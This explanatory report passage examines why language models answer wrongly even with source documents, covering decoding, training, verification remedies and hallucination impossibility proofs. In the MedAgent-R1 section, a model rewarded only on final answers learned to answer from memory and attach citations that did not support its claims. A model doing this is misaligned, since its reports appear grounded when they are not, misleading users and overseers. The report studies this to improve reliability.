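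We can estimate how much such sources are worth by treating each one as a vote that has the same probability $p$ of being right. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ votes is given in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent votes, the variance is just $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of votes. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

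$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to $5/3.4 \approx 1.5$ independent ones. Adding more sources of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$.

This changes the earlier odds calculation, in which memory favoured a wrong value by 99 to 1 and one passage was ten-to-one evidence against it. Five independent sources of that strength multiply the odds against the wrong value by $10^5$, which reduces its probability to about 0.1%. If the five are equivalent to only 1.47 independent sources, they multiply those odds by roughly $10^{1.47} \approx 30$, and the probability is still about 77%.

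A careful reasoner would discount copied sources, but models may not discount them at all. In the experiments described earlier, repeating a passage made models more likely to follow it. This helps when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, but it does harm when the passage itself contains the mistake.

### When the reader repeats its mistake

So far the errors have been in the sources, but the model can also misread sources that are all correct. Suppose it misreads any one source 5% of the time, and we take the majority answer from five readings. If the misreadings are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are:

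$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.12\%$$

If the model instead repeats each misreading across all five sources, all five readings are wrong together and the error rate stays at 5%. If half of the errors repeat this way and the rest are independent, the rate falls only to about 2.5%.

Adding independent sources can correct a mistake that some sources share, but not one that the model makes with every source. Five correct guidelines won't help a model that overlooks the dialysis exception each time, because it will take the general threshold of 95 g/L from all five. If the original wording caused the misreading, a guideline worded or laid out differently might help, such as one with a separate table for dialysis patients.

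Extra sources may not help if a model misreads them all in the same way. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* reports an experiment that changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win. When every sentence containing the answer had been changed, the model trained on single passages still gave the old answer 74.7% of the time, and the model trained on 100 passages did so 71.3% of the time. These are old models, but the extra passages hardly reduced the error.

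Using a different model for each reading may not make the errors independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often produced a different answer.

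*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This overlap limits how much agreement among several checkers can prove. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

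## Which remedies reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

Telling a model to answer only from the document, in a conversation where it hasn't yet given an answer, makes it less likely to fall back on memory. This takes almost no extra work and has some of the best evidence of any remedy. Changing how the model picks its words, retraining it and checking its claims afterwards can also help, but some of the published gains shrank or reversed in later tests. Misreadings are harder to fix than retained answers. Making a model follow good documents more closely also usually makes it follow bad ones more closely.

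### Instructions and fresh conversations

Telling a model to use only the document helps when it has read the passage but answers from memory instead. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, this instruction made all five models follow the document about 100% of the time. His results also support starting a new chat, because all five models followed a document less often once their own answer was in the conversation. Someone who doubts an answer about tarvolin will probably do better pasting the guideline into a new chat than arguing with the model in the old one. The main drawback is having to repeat any details about the patient.

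Sun, Bai and Dredze found that the instruction works less well when the model has to infer the answer. It also can't fix a misreading. For example, a model that applies the general threshold of 95 g/L to a dialysis patient is already using only the document. There is more evidence that asking the model to reason in steps helps with misreadings. In the tests on exceptions described earlier, extended reasoning almost closed the gap between the facts that Qwen3 32B handled well and those it handled badly. Extended reasoning also makes answers slower and more expensive.

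### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step in which software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed this step to weaken the pull of memory. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with the passage and again without it, then favours tokens that the passage made more likely:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid \text{context, question}) - \alpha \log p(y \mid \text{question})$$

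Here $y$ is a possible next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. The software turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose a model's memory strongly favours the outdated tarvolin threshold of 100 g/L, and the guideline only partly changes its answer.

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ |
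| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 g/L (wrong) | 95% | 60% | 11% |
| 105 g/L (right) | 5% | 40% | 89% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the right answer gets a weight of $0.4^2/0.05 = 3.2$ and the wrong one gets $0.6^2/0.95 \approx 0.38$. The right answer's share is therefore $3.2/3.58 \approx 89\%$, compared with 40% under ordinary decoding, which would have kept the mistake.

Context-aware decoding can also do harm. If the model's memory had been right and the guideline had contained a misprint, the same calculation would have given the misprint a probability of 89%. The method can also strengthen a misreading. If the model has no preference between 95 and 105 from memory, but misreads the guideline and gives 95 a probability of 60% for a dialysis patient, context-aware decoding raises that to 69%.

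In the first tests, the method raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that followed Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names from 9.6% to 37.7%. LLaMA 30B is an early model that was not trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on the original passages rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The method helped least in models that already read well, and it lowered FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy on the original passages from 85.5% to 82.5%.

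A retest on somewhat newer models gave poor results. For each model, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 400 questions that the model had got wrong in three different wordings, then supplied an accurate passage. The test therefore measures residual errors almost entirely. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key, and its last column shows the researchers' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing.

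| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ | Adaptive Regime Routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 21.8% | 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 25.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% | 66.0% | 84.3% |

Part of the fall in exact-match scores comes from the form of the answers. Context-aware decoding also changes how likely a model is to end its answer, so Qwen tended to stop early and answer "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark", while Llama 3 copied whole sentences that contained the right name. Exact matching counts both as wrong. Scores that give partial credit also fell for all four models, though they too penalize long answers.

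Adaptive Regime Routing compares the model's highest probability with and without the passage. If the passage raises that probability, the method gives more weight to the passage. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the model's memory. When the passage was false and the memory was right, the method kept the right answer 16% to 33% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for ordinary decoding. But it is most likely to preserve the errors to which the model assigns the highest probability without the passage. In the tarvolin example, the passage lowers the highest probability from 95% to 60%, so the method would favour memory and cut the right answer's probability from 40% to about 32%.

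Other variants try to correct the model only when the passage conflicts with its memory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention, and applied the correction only when it predicted one. In their tests on Llama 2 13B, ordinary context-aware decoding raised the score on swapped names from 36.4% to 53.9%, but lowered the score on TriviaQA, where conflicts are rarer, from 86.1% to 48.9%. With the classifier, the scores were 65.5% and 86.1%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) similarly backs off from the correction at any token where the context barely changes the model's probabilities.

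Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). The methods also require the model's probabilities, so people can't use them through a service that returns only text.

### Rewarding quotation

Training can change what a model tends to do without any special decoding. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) describes Quote-Tuning, a method for training models to quote. For each question, the model wrote several answers. A program then measured the share of each answer's 25-character strings that also appeared in Wikipedia. The researchers paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one with more matches.

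Training raised Llama 2 7B's matching share from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from another source. On the first set, its answers also became slightly more similar to the reference answers. Instructing the untrained model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised its matching share on that set to just 36.2%. Picking the best of 32 answers from the untrained model reached 50.4%, but took far more computation for each question.

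In Quote-Tuning, the model quoted from memory without a source text, so the method makes answers easier to check but doesn't directly treat the errors that remain when a model is given the source. If the memorized text came from an old guideline, the training could make an outdated answer more fluent. A developer could give the same reward for quoting a supplied passage, but a model can quote the right sentence and still apply it to the wrong patient.

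### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tried to reward the link between a claim and its evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to search medical guidelines, a drug and disease database, and research abstracts, then list its evidence with citations and give an answer. The model first learned from about 38,000 examples generated by stronger models. During reinforcement learning, it then tried each question eight times, and training favoured the attempts with the highest reward.

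When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add references afterwards.

The researchers then made the credit for a right answer conditional on the evidence. Leaving out two smaller terms about the searches, the reward is

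$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}$$

The term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passages it cites. If every probability is above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average. Otherwise, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and a right answer gets no credit.

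For example, a right answer whose claims have an average support score of 0.9 scores $1 + 0.45 = 1.45$. A right answer with one unsupported claim scores −0.25, which is less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer with well-supported claims. This strongly rewards using the documents, as judged by the separate model.

With this reward, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and its accuracy was 75.1%. GPT-4o, running the same searches, was more accurate (84.3%) but had a higher rate of unsupported claims (8.8%). When Chen and colleagues removed only the condition on credit for right answers, the trained model's rate of unsupported claims rose to 12.8%.

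In the test most relevant to memory, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the full reward, but by only 5 points for the model trained only on final answers. The full reward had made the answers depend more on the documents. But the researchers did not supply gold passages or record each model's answers from memory, so we don't know how many retained answers the training removed. They also warn that their checks can miss omitted caveats, which are a common source of specialist errors. Each question took about eight extra seconds of computing.

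### Training without names

A more drastic approach is to stop the model from learning competing facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other named things in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same placeholder within a document, but the placeholder changed between documents, so the model could follow a text without learning facts about the people and things it named. Software made the same replacements in each question and passage, then restored the names in the answer.

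The researchers trained matched pairs of small models, one on ordinary text and one on masked text. They then trained both models in each pair further on each test's practice questions. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary model | Masked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, no passage | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
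| Natural Questions, with the passage | 25.9% | 30.6% |

The masked model lost nearly all its recall of facts about named things and read somewhat better. But in another comparison, which used complete evidence, the ordinary model scored 91.2% and the masked model 92.0%. The gap was wider when the researchers cut the evidence short (82.3% against 86.1%) or added misleading sentences (78.5% against 82.6%). Removing memory seems to help more when the evidence is poor than when it is complete, although the size of the benefit varies between tests.

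Cohen and colleagues' masking also leaves in details that can cause specialist errors. They kept numbers, dates and quantities because the text would have been hard to understand without them, and their list of names to mask has no category for diseases. A model trained on the masked text could still learn that 95 g/L goes with chronic kidney disease and apply that threshold to a dialysis patient. The software also missed 10% to 13% of the names.

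The drawback is that the model stores few facts, so someone has to supply them. Developers could apply the method to an existing model, but the effect is weaker. Further training on masked text raised one model's average score with passages from 43.1 to 46.8, while its recall without passages fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. Nobody has tested the method on a model close to the size of today's best ones.

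### Quotation by software

Some errors arise only when the model paraphrases the source. Software can prevent these by copying a sentence from the document into the answer, so that the model only chooses which sentence to copy. This keeps 170 beats per minute from becoming 175, and "should be considered" from becoming "is recommended". For tarvolin, the reader would see both thresholds and the words "except in patients on dialysis".

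Software that replaces unsupported claims with sentences from the source can still choose the wrong sentence. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) give an example in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In a restaurant summary, their software replaced an unsupported claim about the "classy and casual" atmosphere with a sentence saying that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was copied exactly from the source, but it did not describe the atmosphere.

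### Checking and repairing each claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested three ways to repair doubtful claims in a model's finished answer, which were to delete them, replace them with text copied from the source, or have another model rewrite them. They used a public collection of source-based answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. A detector flagged 916 suspicious answers, a program split them into 7,926 claims, and Qwen2.5 32B estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The software applied a repair when that probability was below 50%. If a rewrite failed a further check, the software tried source text instead, and it deleted the claim only if that failed too.

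Three other uses of language models as judges then measured how many answers still contained something unsupported.

| Judge | Before repair | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

The judges' results rank the remedies in the same order but differ on the size of the improvement. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points when Qwen was the judge, but by only 4 when Gemma was. Gemma is clearly a poor judge, since it labelled as clean only 2.3% of the answers that people had marked clean. Qwen did so for just 25.6%, and it had also been used to select the claims for repair, so the larger improvement may be partly due to its judgments matching its own earlier ones.

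Deletion looks best partly because it leaves less text to criticize. It kept 64.3% of the original text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. Nobody measured whether the shorter answers were still useful. In an answer about dosing, deleting a wrong exception could leave a general rule that looks complete.

The checker also raised many false alarms. It flagged 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, but 60% of the claims it flagged had no such annotation. As a result, the software edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Some of those edits may have caught errors that the annotators missed, but others may have introduced new ones, as in the cardiology audit, where rewriting made 15 of 75 correct claims wrong.

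Checking each claim against the source passage can catch both retained answers and misreadings, because the check doesn't depend on why the claim is wrong. The checker must interpret the passage more accurately than the first model did.

### Asking a second model

A second model can provide an independent reading only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Picking at random among three wrong options would produce a match about 33% of the time. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have published no link between the models.

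Suppose a second model also errs on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then repeat $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of the first model's mistakes. If we accept an answer whenever the two models agree, we would accept those mistakes, and the agreement would look like independent support.

Models can make these shared errors consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually repeated it across several attempts. However, there were only 12 shared wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant. On one question, every model chose D although the key listed B, so the key may have been wrong.

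Choosing a checker from another developer should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors between models with shared characteristics. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models, which people would want as checkers. These results come mostly from questions without a source passage. Two models might share fewer errors when both have the guideline, or they might both miss the same exception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concluded that better individual models or grounding would improve reliability more than consensus would.

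### What deference costs

Several of these remedies work by making a model defer to the document, which is a good idea only if the document is right. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far this deference goes in medicine. They took 203 questions about the results of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

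Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were asked whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. They mostly gave the answer that the altered reports supported. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often, on average, than for the genuine treatments. With the reports in the context, up to 80% of the answers about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was odd.

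These answers are not quite recommendations, because the questions began with words like "Given these studies", and a model that reported the studies' findings was following the prompt. A doctor would still have pointed out that something was wrong with a trial of mustard gas.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In the first, another model flagged implausible evidence. In the second, each model answered from memory and then saw that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the false evidence.

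Making models more resistant has the opposite cost. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open models a question, then asked it again after saying that several other models all agreed on a different answer. They measured two rates:

- **Resistance** is how often a model keeps its right answer when the others are wrong.
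- **Receptivity** is how often a model gives up its wrong answer when the others are right.

Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts meant to make models less easily led. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the strongest earlier method raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The other prompts had similar trade-offs, including one that Hussain and Nielbo had written specifically to avoid them. On each of three question sets, the results lay close to a straight line.

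We can work out when such a trade is worthwhile. If a share $w$ of the disagreements come from wrong claims by the other models, the strongest method helps only when

$$7.9\,w > 15.3\,(1 - w), \quad \text{which means } w > 66\%$$

The other models would have to be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The test used claims by other models, so the figure may not apply to documents, but the reasoning does. A current guideline from a medical society is right in most of its disagreements with a model, so deferring to it should reduce errors. Deferring to pages from an open web search may not. Jiang and colleagues show that no fixed strength of context-aware decoding suits both situations.

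Asking the models to reason before answering was a partial exception. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, but had no clear effect on either measure in subjects that depend on recall. A model can't derive a treatment threshold from first principles, so it can't detect a misprinted one in a guideline by reasoning alone. Reasoning can still help it work out which of two printed thresholds applies to a patient on dialysis.

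## Can supplying source text ever remove these errors completely?

Supplying source text can't remove these errors completely, because an answer that follows its source perfectly will repeat any mistake in the source. Software can remove copying errors, and a good enough model could make misreadings very rare. Several well-known proofs conclude that language models must make errors, but they don't directly apply to questions whose answers are in the context.

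### Copying, reading and the source

If a model has the tarvolin guideline and still gives the wrong threshold for a patient on dialysis, it may have miscopied the number or misread the guideline, or the guideline itself may be wrong.

Copying errors can disappear entirely if software inserts the guideline's own sentence. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of this idea in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*. They prove that a language model connected to an oracle, meaning a source that always returns the right answer, never hallucinates if it simply outputs the oracle's reply. They present this as a theory of why retrieval works, but the proof covers only copying from a perfect source, because the system never has to interpret the reply.

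Adding more text can't guarantee that a model will stop making reading errors, because the same model has to interpret the added text. If a model misreads a sentence 2% of the time and a clearer restatement prevents nine in ten of those mistakes, 0.2% of its answers will still be wrong.

Commercial systems can also fail when the retrieved text contains the right answer. In a pilot test of one vendor's system, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that this accounted for a third of the failures, with the system either declining to answer or answering incorrectly. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that every proof it examined failed for reasons that retrieval would not have fixed. In one, the model stated a false claim as if it were background knowledge, and nothing required it to look the claim up. The paper did not test retrieval, though,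 and research mathematics is much harder than reading a guideline.

Letting a model run its own series of searches doesn't avoid the problem. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding hallucinations as a risk of such systems, since each step can build on an earlier mistake.

Errors in the source remain even if the model reads and copies it perfectly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes a search engine that, in May 2024, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to web pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) presents a method for keeping answers close to retrieved text and acknowledges that the method may faithfully reproduce incorrect content.

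If a model misreads 0.5% of source passages and 1% of the passages are themselves wrong, about 1.5% of its answers will be wrong. Reading every passage correctly would only reduce that to 1%.

### A question that defeats every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best-known impossibility proof. It defines a language model as any computable function that turns one piece of text into another. A "ground truth" function gives the single correct output for every input, and the model learns only from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. The model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it gets at least one input wrong.

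The proof uses diagonalization. We list the models, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions, then choose the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. In this small example, we add one to each model's answer on the diagonal to get the correct answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | **7** | 4 | 9 |
| Model B | 7 | **5** | 9 |
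| Model C | 2 | 5 | **8** |
| "Correct" answer | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The correct answers can be defined so that model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. This works for any list of models that a program could generate, however long. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

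The input could include the tarvolin guideline, but the proof would not use its meaning. If a model read the guideline and answered 105, the proof could still define 105 as wrong. The theorem shows that no model can learn every conceivable function, which doesn't mean that a model must fail at reading a threshold from a page. Xu and colleagues call their theorem about all computable models "inapplicable" to models that use external knowledge, because those models learn about the truth from more than training examples.

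They do identify one kind of error that source text can't remove. Some questions take more computation than a model can perform, such as whether a long list of interlocking conditions can all be true at once, so supplying the conditions isn't enough for the model to work out the answer. A contract could in principle contain such a problem, but looking up a treatment threshold doesn't involve one.

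### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, offer a statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They make these assumptions:

- The training documents are independent, contain no falsehoods and state at most one such fact each.
- There are far more plausible false claims than true ones.
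- The training data gives no clue to which unseen claims are true.
- The model is calibrated, so the claims it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.
- The model writes without a prompt.

With at least 99% probability, the hallucination rate $h$ then satisfies

$$h \ge m - c - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents $n$. The term $c$ measures how miscalibrated the model is, and $|F|/|H|$ is the ratio of true claims to false ones.

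The proof starts from the statistical finding that the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must assign unseen claims a total probability of about 20%. The model can't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, and most are false, so nearly all of that 20% falls on false claims. With a million documents, a million false claims for every true one and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the probability of a false claim is $20\% - 0.03\% - 0.7\% \approx 19.3\%$.

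*Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem claims separately that some hallucination is unavoidable and that its rate is roughly the share of missing facts. The proof concerns facts the model has never seen, so neither claim covers a question whose answer is in the context. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" that errors about a supplied document must occur, since one could check each answer against the document and discard the mistakes. That would require a checker that reads reliably, and the checker in the heart guideline audit did not.

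Kalai and colleagues later extended the theory to prompts, and it applies to models that search for sources. They compare writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid. A model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them, minus some correction terms. This bound can be close to zero when the answer is in the context, because a good reader can easily tell that 105 is valid and 95 is not.

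Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient way to store random facts leaves the model highly confident in some false ones, even after ideal training on perfect data. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) estimates how much memory a model needs to avoid this. A model needs at least $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits per fact to recognise every true fact and accept only a share $\beta$ of false ones, which is about 6.6 bits for $\beta = 1\%$ and 10 bits for $\beta = 0.1\%$. Supplying the source text eases this limit because the model no longer has to store the fact.

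### What "I don't know" changes

A model could avoid all errors by never answering. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model that answers a fixed database of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, and Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't apply to it because it isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants.

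Xu and colleagues allow a model to refuse any number of questions. But if it answers one outside its training data, they can construct a ground truth that makes the answer wrong.

A system can avoid errors by abstaining, but it then answers fewer questions. Imamura (2026) studies this trade-off for yes-or-no questions in formal mathematics in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. For some pairs of sets, no program can answer "yes" to every question from one and "no" to every question from the other, so a program that is never wrong must leave some of those questions unanswered. Specialist questions about a guideline are rarely of this kind, but a claim of zero errors on them still means little without the share of questions the system answered.

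A system also has to abstain in the right cases. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, CustomGPT.ai declined to answer ordinary questions 289 times, and in 258 of those cases the search had returned no sources. Declining when the search finds nothing prevents some unsupported guesses, but it won't stop a system from misreading a passage it has found.

### Making errors rare

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never make a mistake. If we toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, but their total probability is about one in a million. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning to reply to Xu and colleagues, proving that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as small as we like, given enough data whose answers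 are all acceptable.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a crude program that memorizes the answers to all short questions in its training data and returns nothing for the rest. With enough examples, its training data will include nearly every short question that people ask. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires more examples than that. They don't propose this as a practical method. They argue that practical errors must come from the data or the training method, since the diagonal argument can't explain them.

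The theorem assumes that training questions and later ones come from the same distribution. A guideline published after training can break that assumption. A tiny average error rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If one question in 1,000 concerns dialysis and the model gets all of those wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove that a model can receive retrieved documents and still not learn from its rewards when to decline to answer. Their example is a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. The model should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Retrieved documents could help the model tell which is true. But if the supervisor who rewards the model's answers during training can't check this one, because checking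 takes more resources than the supervisor has, a plausible made-up conclusion earns the same reward whether or not the study exists. Those rewards therefore can't teach the model when to decline.

The argument holds for rewards on those answers, but the model might learn the right habit from other answers that the supervisor has the resources to check. Mason and Anand also say that their result applies to checks made while a system is in use, not to preparing training data offline. A gold passage also makes checking much easier, at least for quotations.

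*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes another impossibility proof, by Karpowicz, who concludes that a model combining knowledge in a non-trivial way can't meet four conditions at once: representing knowledge truthfully, conserving information, revealing everything relevant and giving the best answer its knowledge allows. This doesn't mean that every such model must state falsehoods, because it could give up one of the other three conditions.

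### When to follow the context

Pham and Tran study the choice between the context and the model's memory. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0, then multiply the average by 100. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that give the right answer. For a fixed rule, such as "follow the context", the score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0)$$

The score is $S(1)$ when every context is right and $S(0)$ when every context is wrong. The formula assumes that collections of documents differ only in their share of right contexts.

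Suppose that following the context scores 68 when the context is right and −65 when it is wrong, while ignoring it always scores 10.

| Share of right contexts | Follow the context | Ignore the context | Choose the better rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 61.4 | 10 | 61.4 |
| 75% | 34.8 | 10 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | −31.8 | 10 | 10 |

Following the context is better only when more than 56% of contexts are right. Someone who knows this share, $\pi$, for each collection can pick the better rule for it, so they always do at least as well as either fixed rule. Pham and Tran prove this for all fixed rules. Plotted against $\pi$, each fixed rule's score is a straight line, and the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of these lines.

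Knowing $\pi$ doesn't reveal which pages are wrong. When 95% of contexts are right, the better rule in the table still follows the wrong page in the other 5% of cases.

AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, is designed to adapt without knowing $\pi$ by pushing the model harder towards the context when the context changes the model's probabilities more. Pham and Tran prove that a measure of disagreement can't help choose between two sources if it behaves the same way whichever source is right. In Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD's push towards wrong contexts averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when that answer was also wrong. In 267 cases where the context was wrong and the model knew the answer, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

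### The GRACE experiments

To test their theory, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with four versions of the context: one correct, one missing a needed fact, one that replaces that fact with a false one, and one that includes both the true fact and the false one. The question stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the context. The main test used 675 questions in all four versions.

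In a comparison of 13 existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no method did well on both right and wrong contexts, although some methods ran only on Llama. With Qwen, methods that followed the context or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. GenRead, which ignores the retrieved context, scored 1 and −2.

Pham and Tran's system has the model write notes on what it learned in training, in six separate runs. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports the information in the context separately from what it learned, and another trained program chooses an answer. The user supplies $\pi$. The system gives no answer if no candidate has a probability above 50%.

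The value of $\pi$, the share of contexts that the user says are right, changes the odds of any answer that comes from the context. The model was trained on data in which 25% of contexts were right. If it gives an answer from the context a probability of 40%, and the user sets $\pi$ to 75%, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 86%.

When one context in four was correct, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. Pham and Tran also varied the proportion of correct contexts and gave their system the true value of $\pi$. The table shows the system's lead over the best existing method at each proportion.

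| Share of right contexts | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |

The system's lead disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%, where following the context is already the best rule. It was never significantly worse than the best existing method, but it was still far from perfect on wrong contexts, scoring 17.9 with Qwen and −4.1 with Llama.

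Pham and Tran developed the system on GRACE, so they also tested it once on *ClashEval*, after writing down their hypotheses. In their version, 89% of the documents contained altered information. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 11.1 points better than an ordinary prompt. GenRead scored higher, at −9.5, by ignoring the documents and declining 62% of the questions. The system was also overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

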